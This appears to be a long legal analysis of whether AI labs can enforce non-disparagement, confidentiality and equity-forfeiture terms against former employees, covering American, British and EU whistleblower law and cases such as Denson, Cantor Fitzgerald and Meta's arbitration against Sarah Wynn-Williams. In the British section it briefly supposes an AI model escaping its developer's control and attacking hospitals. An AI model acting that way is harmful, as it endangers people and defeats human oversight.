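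Legislators have more freedom, because they can change the rules without finding that anyone violated the Constitution. The SEC did something similar in May 2026, even though it had won in court. Its *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) ended the ban on denials and promised not to enforce existing bans. The agency knew of no case that it had reopened because of a denial. It also found that social media had blurred the line between public and private statements, and that its policy could make it appear to be shielding itself from criticism. Bloomberg Government's *SEC ‘Gag Rule’ Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* (2026) noted that the agency acted on policy grounds and did not address the constitutional issues. On 29 June, the Supreme Court declined to hear the challenge to the old rule, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's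 *Powell v. SEC* (2026).

A legislature could apply the same reasoning in a rule for labs. It could allow a non-disparagement term only in the settlement of a known dispute, and require the term to cover only that dispute and to have an end date. It could also forbid labs to make vested equity depend on silence, while letting them protect technical secrets for as long as the information stays secret. Such a law would restrict which promises a company can enforce without restricting what anyone may say. Congress took this approach to sexual harassment and assault in the Speak Out Act.

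## Whether American courts would enforce the terms

An AI lab that sued a former employee for speaking would rely mainly on state contract law, so the outcome could depend on the state. The lab would have to prove that the employee made a binding promise and broke it. American judges do not seem to have ruled on any lab's exit agreement, so the best guide is how they have treated other employers' contracts.

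### Promises signed for nothing new

OpenAI staff who signed in return for units they already owned have a strong defence, because a promise without consideration is not binding. Section 1605 of California's Civil Code requires consideration to be a benefit "to which the promisor is not lawfully entitled", and vested equity hardly fits that description.

OpenAI could answer that former employees agreed when they joined to sign a general release when they left. But a general release normally waives only legal claims, so they had not obviously agreed to a lifelong ban on criticism. This argument would be much stronger if the equity plan had defined the release to include that ban, because courts usually hold people to contracts they signed, even if they didn't read them.

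A lab can usually avoid this problem by paying the employee a modest sum, because judges rarely ask whether a payment was generous. The company's own promise not to disparage the employee would usually work too, so the mutual agreements that OpenAI kept in force in May 2024 are the hardest to attack on this ground. Anthropic's severance pay would also count, provided that the company didn't already owe it.

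When an employee signs a term at hiring, the job itself is the consideration. States disagree about whether continued employment is enough for terms signed later. Many accept it, but Washington's highest court refused in *Labriola v. Pollard Group* (2004) to enforce a non-compete clause that an employee had signed while already employed, without receiving anything new.

### Jessica Denson and the Trump campaign

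Judges also refuse to enforce promises whose scope they cannot work out. Jessica Denson, who worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, had signed an agreement with confidentiality and non-disparagement terms that had no end date. The agreement defined confidential information to include whatever Trump decided should stay private. Denson also promised not to disparage Trump, his relatives or any of their more than 500 companies.

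In 2017 Denson sued the campaign for sex discrimination and harassment. The campaign responded with a $1.5 million claim against her in arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator decides instead of a judge. The arbitrator ordered her to pay nearly $50,000 in legal costs, and a New York appeals court cancelled that award in 2020.

Judge Paul Gardephe, a federal trial judge in New York, held the campaign's confidentiality and non-disparagement terms invalid in *Denson v. Donald J. Trump for President* (2021). Denson could not have known what she had to keep secret, since Trump could add to it at any time, or whom she had to avoid criticising. Gardephe declined to narrow the terms, finding that the campaign had used them to suppress speech it disliked, not to protect legitimate interests. In 2023 the campaign settled a class action by paying $450,000 and agreeing not to enforce the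 terms against hundreds of other workers.

The ruling would help a former lab employee most against a confidentiality term that covers everything non-public, particularly if the lab can decide later what counts. It would help less against a non-disparagement term such as "Never criticise OpenAI", which is harsh but clear about what it forbids and whom it protects. However, Gardephe also faulted the terms in his case for having no end date, and OpenAI's and Google's terms had none either. His decision applied New York law and does not bind other judges.

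### Pressure, unfairness and public policy

An agreement signed under economic duress does not bind the signer. Financial need was not duress in the EEOC's example of the grandmother, whose employer had offered her extra money and threatened nothing. The facts of *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development* (1984) are much closer to OpenAI's conduct. An excavation firm was still owed about $72,000 for finished work. The other side offered $50,000, take it or leave it, in return for a release, and the firm signed because it faced bankruptcy without the money. A California appeals court set the release aside because the firm had no reasonable alternative and the other side had acted in bad faith by withholding money it owed.

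A lab that withholds vested equity until a leaver promises silence is using similar pressure. But the lab might honestly believe that its plan allows this, and a researcher with savings and several job offers may have a reasonable alternative in refusing and suing. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, though at the time he expected to lose most of what he owned. Under California law, a person who wants to cancel a contract for duress must also act promptly and return what she received for it. The former OpenAI staff received nothing new, so they would have little to return, but someone who waited five years to object would have to explain the delay.

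The doctrine of unconscionability lets a judge refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract. California's Supreme Court explained the test in *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000). The person challenging the contract must show some unfairness in how the parties made it, such as surprise or a take-it-or-leave-it form, and some in its content. Strong evidence of one reduces how much is needed of the other. OpenAI's paperwork had a good deal of both, including a seven-day deadline in some cases, a lifetime ban on disparaging the company and the possible loss of all the equity a person had earned. A judge might still doubt that a researcher whom three rival labs wanted to hire had no power to negotiate.

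Courts can refuse to enforce even a fair bargain if enforcing it would harm the public. In *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000), customers of a securities agent had settled with her over her misconduct and promised not to discuss it with regulators. A California appeals court refused to enforce the promise. Courts readily accept this argument when a contract stops someone from reporting misconduct to an authority. They have been much less willing to free people to talk to the press, and Ashley Overbey won against Baltimore partly because the city is a government.

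A former employee who wins on any of these grounds may still have to comply with the rest of the agreement. California judges can remove an unfair clause or narrow it and enforce what remains. Any separate confidentiality agreement she signed at hiring would also stay in place if she defeated the non-disparagement term.

### Taking back vested equity

These defences matter less if the lab can punish her by cancelling her units instead of suing. Judges disagree about whether a company may do that. Delaware law, which governs many technology companies because they incorporate there, is more favourable to employers than the law of California, where most American AI researchers work.

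The main Delaware precedent is *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024). Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm, owed departing partners deferred payments over four years, but its partnership agreement let it stop paying anyone who competed with it during that time. Six former partners sued for the money. A lower court found the restriction unreasonable, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed.

The justices distinguished a forfeiture condition from a non-compete clause. A non-compete clause can stop people from earning a living, so judges check that it is reasonable. Under a forfeiture condition, a person can still take any job, but she loses a benefit under terms she accepted in advance. Judges should therefore enforce the condition unless it is unconscionable, the company acted in bad faith, or there are other extraordinary circumstances.

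The partners were wealthy people in a partnership, so it was unclear whether ordinary employees would face the same rule. A federal appeals court put that question to the Delaware Supreme Court in a case about Robert Rutledge, a plant manager who left the car-parts company LKQ for a competitor. His stock agreements required him to return his company shares, or the money from selling them, if he did this. In *LKQ v. Rutledge*, decided in December 2024, the Delaware court answered that the rule is not limited to partnerships.

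A lab could use the same reasoning against a critic. It would argue that the researcher with $1.5 million of vested units can say whatever she likes, as long as she accepts losing them. Neither Delaware ruling concerned speech, but the distinction between banning an act and making someone forfeit a benefit for it doesn't depend on what the act is.

The rulings are less useful to a lab that introduces the condition on a person's last day, because Cantor Fitzgerald and LKQ had both written their conditions into the agreements that granted the money. OpenAI's position in 2024 was in between. The holding company's documents gave it broad power over units, but the promise of silence came later, in the release. Delaware law generally requires a company to use this kind of discretionary power in good faith, and a researcher could argue that using it to suppress criticism was an abuse.

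California's law against restraining people from their work, now section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code, forbids penalties for competing as well as outright bans. The state's Supreme Court held this in *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.* (1965), where a company had cancelled a retired employee's pension because he went to work for a competitor. Cantor Fitzgerald's condition would therefore probably be unenforceable in California.

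That law protects the right to work, not speech, so it does not by itself let a critic keep their equity. It might help someone whose job involves public comment. A California appeals court applied it to confidentiality terms in *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020). The court found that a trading firm had defined its secrets so broadly that a former employee could hardly work in his field again, and it refused to enforce the terms even though an arbitrator had done so. A safety researcher who could not discuss AI evaluation with a new employer would have a similar argument.

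Former employees might also challenge the terms under wage law. Section 206.5 of California's Labor Code forbids an employer to demand a release before paying wages it owes. If vested units are wages, OpenAI's letter looks unlawful. The state's Supreme Court held in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009) that a stockbroker who resigned before his restricted shares vested had not earned them and so had lost no wages, which leaves room to argue that vested shares are different. But in *Shah v. Skillz* (2024) an appeals court decided that stock options are not wages. Courts could decide either way on OpenAI's unusual profit-sharing units.

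The choice of governing law could therefore decide who keeps the $1.5 million. Under section 925 of the Labor Code, an employer may not require someone who lives and works in California, as a condition of employment, to accept another state's law or a court elsewhere if this would deprive her of California's protection. She can cancel such a clause unless her own lawyer represented her in negotiating it. In *NuVasive v. Miles* (2018), a Delaware judge applied Delaware law to a senior executive's non-compete clause because the executive had been represented in this way. A researcher who hires a lawyer to negotiate her contract could therefore lose California's protection.

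Section 925 covers conditions of employment, and an exit agreement arguably isn't one, so a judge might instead apply general choice-of-law rules. Under those rules, courts normally apply the law the parties chose unless doing so would defeat a fundamental policy of a state with a greater interest in the dispute. California's policy on freedom to work is well established, but its policy on freedom to criticise a former employer is much less so. Delaware law therefore has a better chance of applying in a dispute over speech than in one over competition.

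### What the statutes protect

California has the most useful statute for someone who wants to speak publicly. Section 12964.5 of its Government Code, which the Silenced No More Act broadened from January 2022, forbids separation agreements that stop people from disclosing "information about unlawful acts in the workplace". This includes harassment, discrimination and any other conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. Employees do not have to go to an official first. The company must also tell departing employees that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. Some departing OpenAI employees had seven days, which would normally just meet that minimum.

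The Act does not protect a warning about something dangerous but lawful, and employers may still protect trade secrets. It also exempts settlements of claims that an employee has already brought. Its reach beyond ordinary workplace misconduct is untested. If a lab publicly denied a test result, in breach of SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, a former researcher could argue that this was an unlawful act and that she may tell a newspaper about it. The lab would reply that legislators had harassment and discrimination in mind, and that a false public report is not an act "in the workplace". The statute's wording gives her a reasonable case, but she would bear the risk that a court disagreed.

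The federal Speak Out Act has nothing to offer a researcher who is worried about AI, because it concerns only sexual harassment and assault.

Labour law reaches further into ordinary severance agreements. The National Labor Relations Board's *McLaren Macomb* ruling applies to any broad non-disparagement or confidentiality clause that a company offers to employees covered by the National Labor Relations Act. In 2024, a federal appeals court upheld the Board's order against the hospital in that case but did not endorse the Board's new test. The Board's top lawyer withdrew the guidance on the ruling in February 2025, but this did not overturn the ruling.

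The Act excludes supervisors and managers, so it does not protect a research lead who hires and disciplines staff. An employee normally has six months after the company's unlawful act to file a charge. The Act protects workers who act together over their pay and conditions. In the *Jefferson Standard* case of 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. The Act is therefore more likely to protect a former researcher who says that her lab overworks its safety staff than one who says that its models are unsafe. However, the Board judges a clause by its wording, so a charge over an overbroad clause could succeed whatever she went on to say.

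The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy technology company, paid a $225,000 penalty because its separation agreements required departing employees to give up any whistleblower award.

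In July 2024 whistleblowers made a similar complaint about OpenAI in a letter to the SEC's chair that the Washington Post published. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before passing information to federal authorities. They also said its non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against the company.

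The allegations, if true, describe a fairly clear breach of the rule. But the rule protects only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. A lab that misled investors about the safety of its models might well have broken securities law, but one that made a reckless decision and was honest about it might not have. Enforcement is also up to the SEC, so a former employee cannot count on the rule to recover her units.

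Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers have to mention this immunity in contracts with employees that govern confidential information. An employer that doesn't cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the Act.

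The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety groups. It also does not protect someone who reports a danger without suspecting a breach of law, who would have to rely on SB 53 or, if it passes, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The immunity refers to liability under trade-secret law and does not expressly mention contracts, so a lab could try to sue for breach of its confidentiality term instead. Public policy would probably defeat that claim. The immunity also does not guarantee a quick end to a lawsuit. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because the court did not yet have the facts to decide whether the immunity applied.

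### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta's attempt to silence Sarah Wynn-Williams over her memoir, *Careless People*, shows how far a company can get before any judge considers whether its contract is valid. Meta says she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout after her dismissal in 2017 (Eslinger, 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). Unlike OpenAI's former employees, she therefore has no obvious argument that she received nothing for her promise. She argues instead that she signed under duress (Fortune, 2026).

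The *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed by her lawyers at Selendy Gay, gives her side of what followed. The agreement forbade "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta and its officers. It exempted good-faith opinions she offered in later jobs, as long as they were not disparaging. In early March 2025, days before the book came out, Meta threatened her publisher with a defamation claim. A day later it filed an emergency arbitration demand that relied entirely on the non-disparagement clause. The switch made sense because a defamation case would have required Meta to show that the book was false.

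She did not attend the hearing. Her lawyers say that Meta sent the notice to an old email address it knew she no longer used. Her publisher attended and argued that the agreement did not bind it, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025). KQED quotes the emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, as finding that Meta had "established a likelihood of success on the merits" of its claim. He ordered her to stop promoting the book and criticising Meta, and to retract earlier comments as far as she could. The publisher kept selling the book, and it became a bestseller.

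The order has proved broader than its wording suggests. When Gowen refused to lift it, he indicated that she could not even talk informally with legislators, who might repeat her allegations, according to the motion. She testified to a Senate subcommittee nine days later. In 2026 a second arbitrator, who is to decide the whole case, warned that she would breach the order by appearing at any event where she should know her book would be on sale and her presence would probably encourage sales. She sat in silence through her own panel at the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales. Meta then asked for further penalties, citing press reports that the publicity had raised her sales.

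The sums are large for an individual. Meta wants $50,000 for each breach of the agreement, plus other damages and her earnings from the breaches. It separately asked for $1,500 for each alleged breach of the order. Under California law, a fixed sum like the $50,000 must have been a reasonable estimate of likely harm when the parties signed, and a judge might well find that charging it for every critical remark is a penalty.

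In June 2026 she asked a federal court in California to cancel the order and stop the arbitration. Her lawyers argued that the order was an unconstitutional prior restraint because no judge had decided whether her statements were unprotected. They also relied on a 2022 Act that lets people alleging sexual harassment refuse to arbitrate under agreements signed before the dispute arose. She had signed her agreement after the alleged harassment, so they argued that the relevant dispute was the one over her disclosures, which arose years later.

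On 4 September the judge ruled against her because she had taken part in the arbitration for more than a year before suing (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). Because the ruling was based on her delay, it gives other former employees little guidance on whether such a clause is valid, but it does show that they should raise objections to arbitration at once. The arbitrator had scheduled the main hearing for October, but no result seems to be public. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) treated the order as still in force on 4 December.

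Gowen's order is weak evidence that Meta would win in court, because he decided urgently and heard only Meta's side on the contract. Denson lost to the Trump campaign before an arbitrator and later won before judges, which also suggests that an arbitrator's ruling may not predict a court's. But American judges can overturn arbitrators only on narrow grounds, and a mistake about the law is usually not one of them, so a lab that puts an arbitration clause in its exit agreement may never need to persuade a judge that the agreement is fair.

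### Promises not to enforce, and lawsuits by labs

Wynn-Williams also argues that Meta had promised not to enforce the terms in this way. Her lawyers cite a 2022 statement to shareholders that Meta did not enforce non-disparagement clauses to prevent discussion of unlawful workplace conduct, and a 2018 announcement about harassment claims and arbitration. A company can lose the right to enforce a contract if it clearly promises not to and someone reasonably acts on that promise.

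This argument matters to former lab staff, who depend on similar assurances. OpenAI's are the safest because it wrote to each former employee individually, and under section 1541 of California's Civil Code a written release ends an obligation even if the company receives nothing for it. Anthropic's assurance about safety concerns was only a co-founder's comment in an online discussion. A former employee could reasonably rely on it, but would be wise to ask for a signed letter.

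No AI lab appears to have sued a former employee in the United States just for criticising it, and Meta's case does not concern AI work. Labs have sued over secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files before he joined OpenAI. Confidentiality terms exist for disputes like this. The labs have a weak case for suing over criticism, which may explain why they haven't done so. It may also be that few people have broken their promises, or that labs expect a lawsuit to attract more attention than the criticism did.

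### The four statements under American law

Suppose that the former researcher lives in California, where she worked for the lab. She signed a confidentiality term at hiring, then a general release with a non-disparagement term and a promise to keep the agreement secret when she left. No statute has changed since. The likely results in court depend on what the lab gave her for signing the second document:

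| Statement | She signed for severance pay | She signed only to keep vested equity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The lab is reckless, in her opinion | Could go either way; the lab does better if she supervised staff | She probably wins | Low with severance pay; fairly high without |
| (b) The unpublished safety test result | The lab probably wins | The lab probably wins | High, unless the result reveals unlawful conduct |
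| (c) The report to an agency | She wins | She wins | High if she suspects a breach of law; moderate if the danger is lawful |
| (d) She signed an exit agreement | She probably wins | She probably wins | Moderate |

Because the lab gave severance pay in return, her promise not to make statement (a) appears binding, and judges often enforce such promises. Her best defence would then be the *McLaren Macomb* rule, which does not protect her if she managed people. Even if the lab won, it would struggle to prove what one remark had cost it. If a company sues someone over a statement on a public issue, California law also lets that person ask a judge to dismiss the case early and make the company pay their legal fees. The state's Supreme Court held in *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002) that this law can apply to contract claims, but that a person who validly promised not to speak gives up its protection.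 Its protection would therefore again depend on whether her promise was valid.

The lab would not need the exit agreement to act on statement (b), because she had already promised confidentiality in exchange for the job and the test result was secret. The trade-secret immunity does not cover publication. Section 12964.5 might protect her if the result showed that the lab had broken the law, but the lab could still object that she had revealed more technical detail than she needed to.

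Statement (c) is the safest. Judges would probably refuse to enforce either promise against her even if no whistleblower statute covered her exact situation, because both the securities cases and *Cariveau* treat contracts that keep information from regulators as harmful in themselves. Her protection is less certain if she reports a danger that involves no violation of law. It would then depend on SB 53, if she counts as a covered employee, or on a judge's general view of public policy.

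The lab would gain little by suing over statement (d), since it could hardly show a loss, and labour law protects most employees who disclose a severance agreement. Her main risk is that the lab would cancel her units and leave her to sue for them. If the equity plan had made secrecy a condition from the start and Delaware law governed it, she might lose $1.5 million over a statement for which a court would not have awarded damages.

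## Whether British and European law would enforce the terms

Under section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a term in an agreement between a worker and an employer has no legal force where it would stop the worker making a protected disclosure. The section applies to confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, whether in a contract signed at hiring or in the settlement of a lawsuit. Google DeepMind's British staff have this protection, which no American statute matches.

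Under this section, a court would ignore the clause only where it blocks a protected disclosure, and could enforce the rest. The Act in effect adds the exception that Andreas Kirsch found missing from Google DeepMind's lifetime ban. How much of the ban a court could enforce depends on what counts as a protected disclosure.

### What counts as a protected disclosure

A disclosure of information qualifies under section 43B if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, damage to the environment, a danger to someone's health or safety, or the deliberate concealment of any of these. The list has included sexual harassment since 6 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*.

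Danger to health or safety is the most useful category for AI staff, because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a law. It covers danger to "any individual", so a warning that a model will cause 30 deaths could qualify in Britain, although it falls below the threshold in California's SB 53. The danger must be past, present or "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about breaches of legal duties, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" to mean more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent might seem to fail that test, but she could argue that people who face a 10 per cent chance of death are already in danger.

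The wrongdoing can also take place abroad and breach foreign law, and someone other than the employer can commit it. A researcher in London could therefore rely on a breach of SB 53 by a lab's American parent company. Sofia Liguori's account of the warnings Google received about its cloud contract with Israel might count as information tending to show a breach of international law. Her opinion that Google was complicit in genocide would not qualify without facts to support it.

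Section 43B excludes any disclosure that is itself a crime. Section 43J would therefore not protect someone who broke the Official Secrets Acts by describing classified work, however serious the danger she revealed.

### Regulators and newspapers

The conditions become stricter the further outside the employer a worker discloses the information. A worker who tells her employer has to meet only the basic test in section 43B. Kirsch used this route in September 2026, when he raised the clause inside Google.

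A worker who goes to a regulator must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, and must choose a regulator that the government has listed as a "prescribed person" for the subject. The second requirement is awkward for AI staff because Britain has no general AI regulator. The Health and Safety Executive and the Information Commissioner are on the list, but each only for its own field. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and would understand a warning best, does not appear to be on it.

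Section 43G covers disclosures to anyone else, including newspapers. The worker must again believe that the information is substantially true, and she must not be acting for personal gain. She also has to meet one of these conditions:

- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells it or a prescribed regulator.
- No regulator is prescribed for the subject, and she reasonably believes that evidence is likely to be concealed or destroyed if she tells her employer.
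- She has already disclosed substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed regulator.

Going public must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal looks at who received the information, how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing, and what the employer did about any earlier warning. A researcher whose managers ignored her report of a dangerous model would have a good case for giving a newspaper the same report. Kirsch's internal complaint would help him less if he wanted to reveal a safety problem, because it reportedly concerned the clause.

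Section 43H relaxes these rules for an "exceptionally serious" failure. The worker does not need to fear punishment or to have tried another channel first, but she must still believe the information is true, seek no personal gain and act reasonably. An AI model that had escaped its developer's control and was attacking hospitals would be a strong candidate, while a prediction that a future model might do so would be a much weaker one.

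Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, warns that section 43J is "not a magic bullet" and that it is much harder to get protection for a disclosure to the media. The ban on disclosures made for personal gain is a particular obstacle for authors, because a former employee who wrote a paid memoir like Sarah Wynn-Williams's book about Meta would have to argue that she had not made her disclosures for the money.

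### Whether former staff are covered

The Act counts former workers as workers, but its ban on retaliation refers to protection "in employment". In 2001 the Court of Appeal held, in a case about health and safety complaints, that the ban protected people only while they still had the job.

The court changed its mind in *Woodward v Abbey National Plc* (2006). Diana Woodward was head of financial institutions at the treasury arm of Abbey National, a bank, until it made her redundant in 1994. She said she had repeatedly warned that the bank was handling investors' money recklessly, and that years later it refused her a reference and blocked her from other work because of those warnings. The judges held that the law allowed such a claim. They did not have to decide whether her account was true, and nobody had tested it. Lord Justice Ward thought it made "no sense at all to protect the current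 employee but not the former employee", since an exposed employer might well dismiss a whistleblower and then keep making her life difficult.

Woodward had given her warnings while she worked for the bank. Ward expressly left open whether the law protects someone who speaks only after leaving, which matters more to people bound by a lifetime ban. The Employment Appeal Tribunal later held that the law can protect a disclosure made after the job has ended, in a case described in Doyle Clayton's *Whistleblowing Laws Apply to Disclosures Made After Termination* (2013). A solicitor named Onyango had left his firm, then written to the firm and to a legal complaints body. The firm reported him to the solicitors' regulator, alleging forgery and dishonesty.

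A former employee still has to prove why the company acted against her. Chris Day, a junior doctor, had raised concerns about patient safety at a London hospital and settled a whistleblowing claim in 2018. The hospital trust then published statements about the settlement, and he sued again. In *Day v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2025), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the Act could cover these statements although Day had left four years earlier. He still lost, because the trust had published the statements to fight a public relations battle and had not been influenced by his original disclosures. An AI lab that attacked a former researcher in the press could offer the same explanation.

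### Criticism that reveals no wrongdoing

Section 43J does not protect a former employee who only expresses a low opinion of the company. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a protected disclosure must contain enough specific facts to be capable of showing wrongdoing. "Google has lost its way" contains no such facts. For remarks like this, a former employee has to rely on the common law, the rules developed by judges in their decisions. No British court appears to have ruled on a lifetime ban on criticising an AI lab.

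A former employee could first argue that she received nothing in return for signing. English law, like American law, requires something in return for a promise, unless the document is a deed. In *Reuse Collections v Sendall* (2014), the High Court refused to enforce restrictions that an employee had accepted years after joining, because the employer had given him nothing real in exchange. This might help Google DeepMind staff who signed the clause after they had started work, but not those who signed it to get the job.

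She could also argue that the clause is an unreasonable restraint of trade. Since the nineteenth century, English judges have refused to enforce limits on a person's work that go further than an employer reasonably needs. A lifelong ban on all criticism would be very hard to justify on that test. But the doctrine protects people's ability to work, and most critics can still take any job they like. The argument works better for a researcher who joins an organisation that evaluates AI models, since she could hardly do her work if she had to leave out every unfavourable finding about Google.

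The common law gives more protection to people who reveal confidential facts. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines for the police gave the *Daily Express* internal documents casting doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal lifted an order against publication because drivers might be wrongly convicted, even though the company had committed no misconduct. An AI lab's unpublished evidence that a widely used model was unreliable would be a close parallel. However, the case concerned a duty of confidence, and it is less clear that the same defence would defeat an express promise not to criticise.

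English judges take express promises seriously. In *ABC v Telegraph Media Group* (2018), the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped the *Daily Telegraph* from publishing allegations of misconduct against a businessman, later named in Parliament as Sir Philip Green. Five employees had settled their complaints for substantial payments and promised confidentiality. The judges thought there was a public interest in upholding settlements reached with independent legal advice. Google's clause is easier to attack because it settled no dispute and many staff seem not to have noticed it.

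The Human Rights Act 1998 gives a British critic an argument that an American critic lacks under the First Amendment. British courts must act compatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression, even when both sides of a case are private. Under the Act, judges should also normally grant a temporary order against publication only if the claimant is likely to win at trial. In *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man who had been fined €1,000 for giving a journalist tax documents belonging to clients of his employer, the accounting firm PwC. The judges accepted that the public may have an interest in conduct that is objectionable but lawful, though they give this less weight than evidence of lawbreaking. Courts must still balance freedom of expression against the company's reputation and contractual rights, so the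 Convention does not make non-disparagement and confidentiality terms void.

Even if Google's clause is valid, the company would gain little by suing over one interview. It would have to prove a loss or persuade a judge to award it the speaker's profits, as the House of Lords did against the spy George Blake in a case it regarded as exceptional. Liguori did not publish a bestseller, so there would probably be little profit to take. Google would also be using a contract to avoid defamation law, under which a company must show serious financial loss and honest opinion is a defence.

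Google's promise of 30 October 2026 not to enforce the clause against leavers gives them a further defence. English law, like American law, can hold a company to such a promise if someone has relied on it. Liguori and Kirsch would find this defence harder to use for what they said on 21 October, because they spoke before the promise. A company can sometimes withdraw such a promise for the future by giving reasonable notice, so current staff have good reason to want the clause deleted from their contracts.

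### The Employment Rights Act 2025

Parliament has since passed a rule that would void more promises of silence, but it would not help someone who wants to raise concerns about AI. The Employment Rights Act 2025 adds section 202A to the 1996 Act. According to CMS's *Discrimination and harassment changes*, the section voids a confidentiality provision to the extent that it stops workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, or about their employer's response. *Non-Disclosure Agreements*, a guide by the trade union law firm Thompsons, adds that the rule extends to non-disparagement clauses. The UK government's *Non Disclosure Agreements factsheet* states that employers may still use NDAs to protect commercially sensitive information and intellectual property.

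The rule will allow some "excepted agreements", so that a victim who wants confidentiality can still have it. The government consulted on the conditions for these from 15 April to 8 July 2026. So far only the power to make the necessary regulations is in force, as Gateley's *The Employment Rights Act 2025* explains. Lawyers expect the rule itself to start in 2027, in September according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*.

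Section 202A will not apply to agreements made before it takes effect. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the lifetime clause in 2024 could not use section 202A to discuss discrimination there. She would have to rely on section 43J and show that her account met the test for a protected disclosure.

### Former staff in the European Union

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive expressly covers people who report information they acquired in a job that has since ended, a point British judges did not settle until 2013. It also covers contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants. Under Article 24, no agreement, policy or condition of employment, including a requirement to arbitrate, can waive or limit the rights the Directive creates.

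A person who follows the Directive's rules is not liable for breaking a secrecy agreement or disclosing trade secrets if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. The American trade-secret immunity covers only confidential reports to officials and lawyers, whereas the Directive can also protect publication.

A former employee may report to her former employer or go directly to the authorities. Before going public, she must normally have reported to the authorities and received no appropriate response within three months, or six in justified cases. She can skip this step if she reasonably believes the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also skip it if reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing.

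The Directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law in certain fields, including product safety and data protection. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extended this protection to reports about breaches of the Act. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems did not change this date.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. A former researcher in Paris who knew that her lab had released such a model without dealing with a serious risk could report this to the authorities, whatever terms she had signed.

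A former employee would have more difficulty under EU law if the danger she disclosed broke no rule. The AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, or to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so many of the concerns that led people to leave Google DeepMind would fall outside it. British law is broader here because it covers dangers to health and safety even when they are lawful.

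The Directive does not apply in Britain, which left the EU before the deadline for adopting it. But a researcher in London who learned that her lab was breaking the AI Act could make a protected disclosure under section 43B, which covers breaches of foreign law. She would have to follow British rules on whom to tell, and the Commission's AI Office does not appear to be a prescribed regulator under them.

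Neither the Directive nor the AI Act forbids non-disparagement terms as such, so each country's law decides whether they can restrict ordinary criticism. France's highest civil court enforced one in 2014 against Patrick Poivre d'Arvor, a television newsreader who had agreed in his dismissal settlement not to criticise his old channel, TF1. He published a book and had to pay €400,000. The court accepted the restriction, which had lasted only 18 months, because it was proportionate. On that reasoning, a lifelong ban signed at hiring would be much harder to defend.

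### The four statements under British law

Suppose that the former researcher worked for the lab in London. When she joined, she signed a confidentiality term, a non-disparagement term with no end date and a promise to keep the agreement secret. She now considers the same four statements:

| Statement | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The lab is reckless, in her opinion | Could go either way | Could go either way if she received severance pay; she probably wins if she received nothing new |
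| (b) The unpublished safety test result | She wins if it shows a real danger and she meets the conditions for going public; otherwise the lab probably wins | The lab probably wins |
| (c) The report to an agency | She wins if the agency is prescribed for the subject; she probably wins if it is not | She wins, with less certainty if the danger is lawful |
| (d) She signed an agreement | Unclear, but the lab has little to sue for | She probably wins |

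Statement (a) contains no facts, so section 43J does not apply. She received a job in return for her promise, so she lacks the defence that would probably succeed for an OpenAI leaver who signed only to keep vested equity. British labour law has no equivalent of the American rule against broad severance terms, so she would have to rely on restraint of trade and freedom of expression, and a judge could reasonably decide either way. If she added that managers had released a model they knew to be unsafe, the statement might be a protected disclosure.

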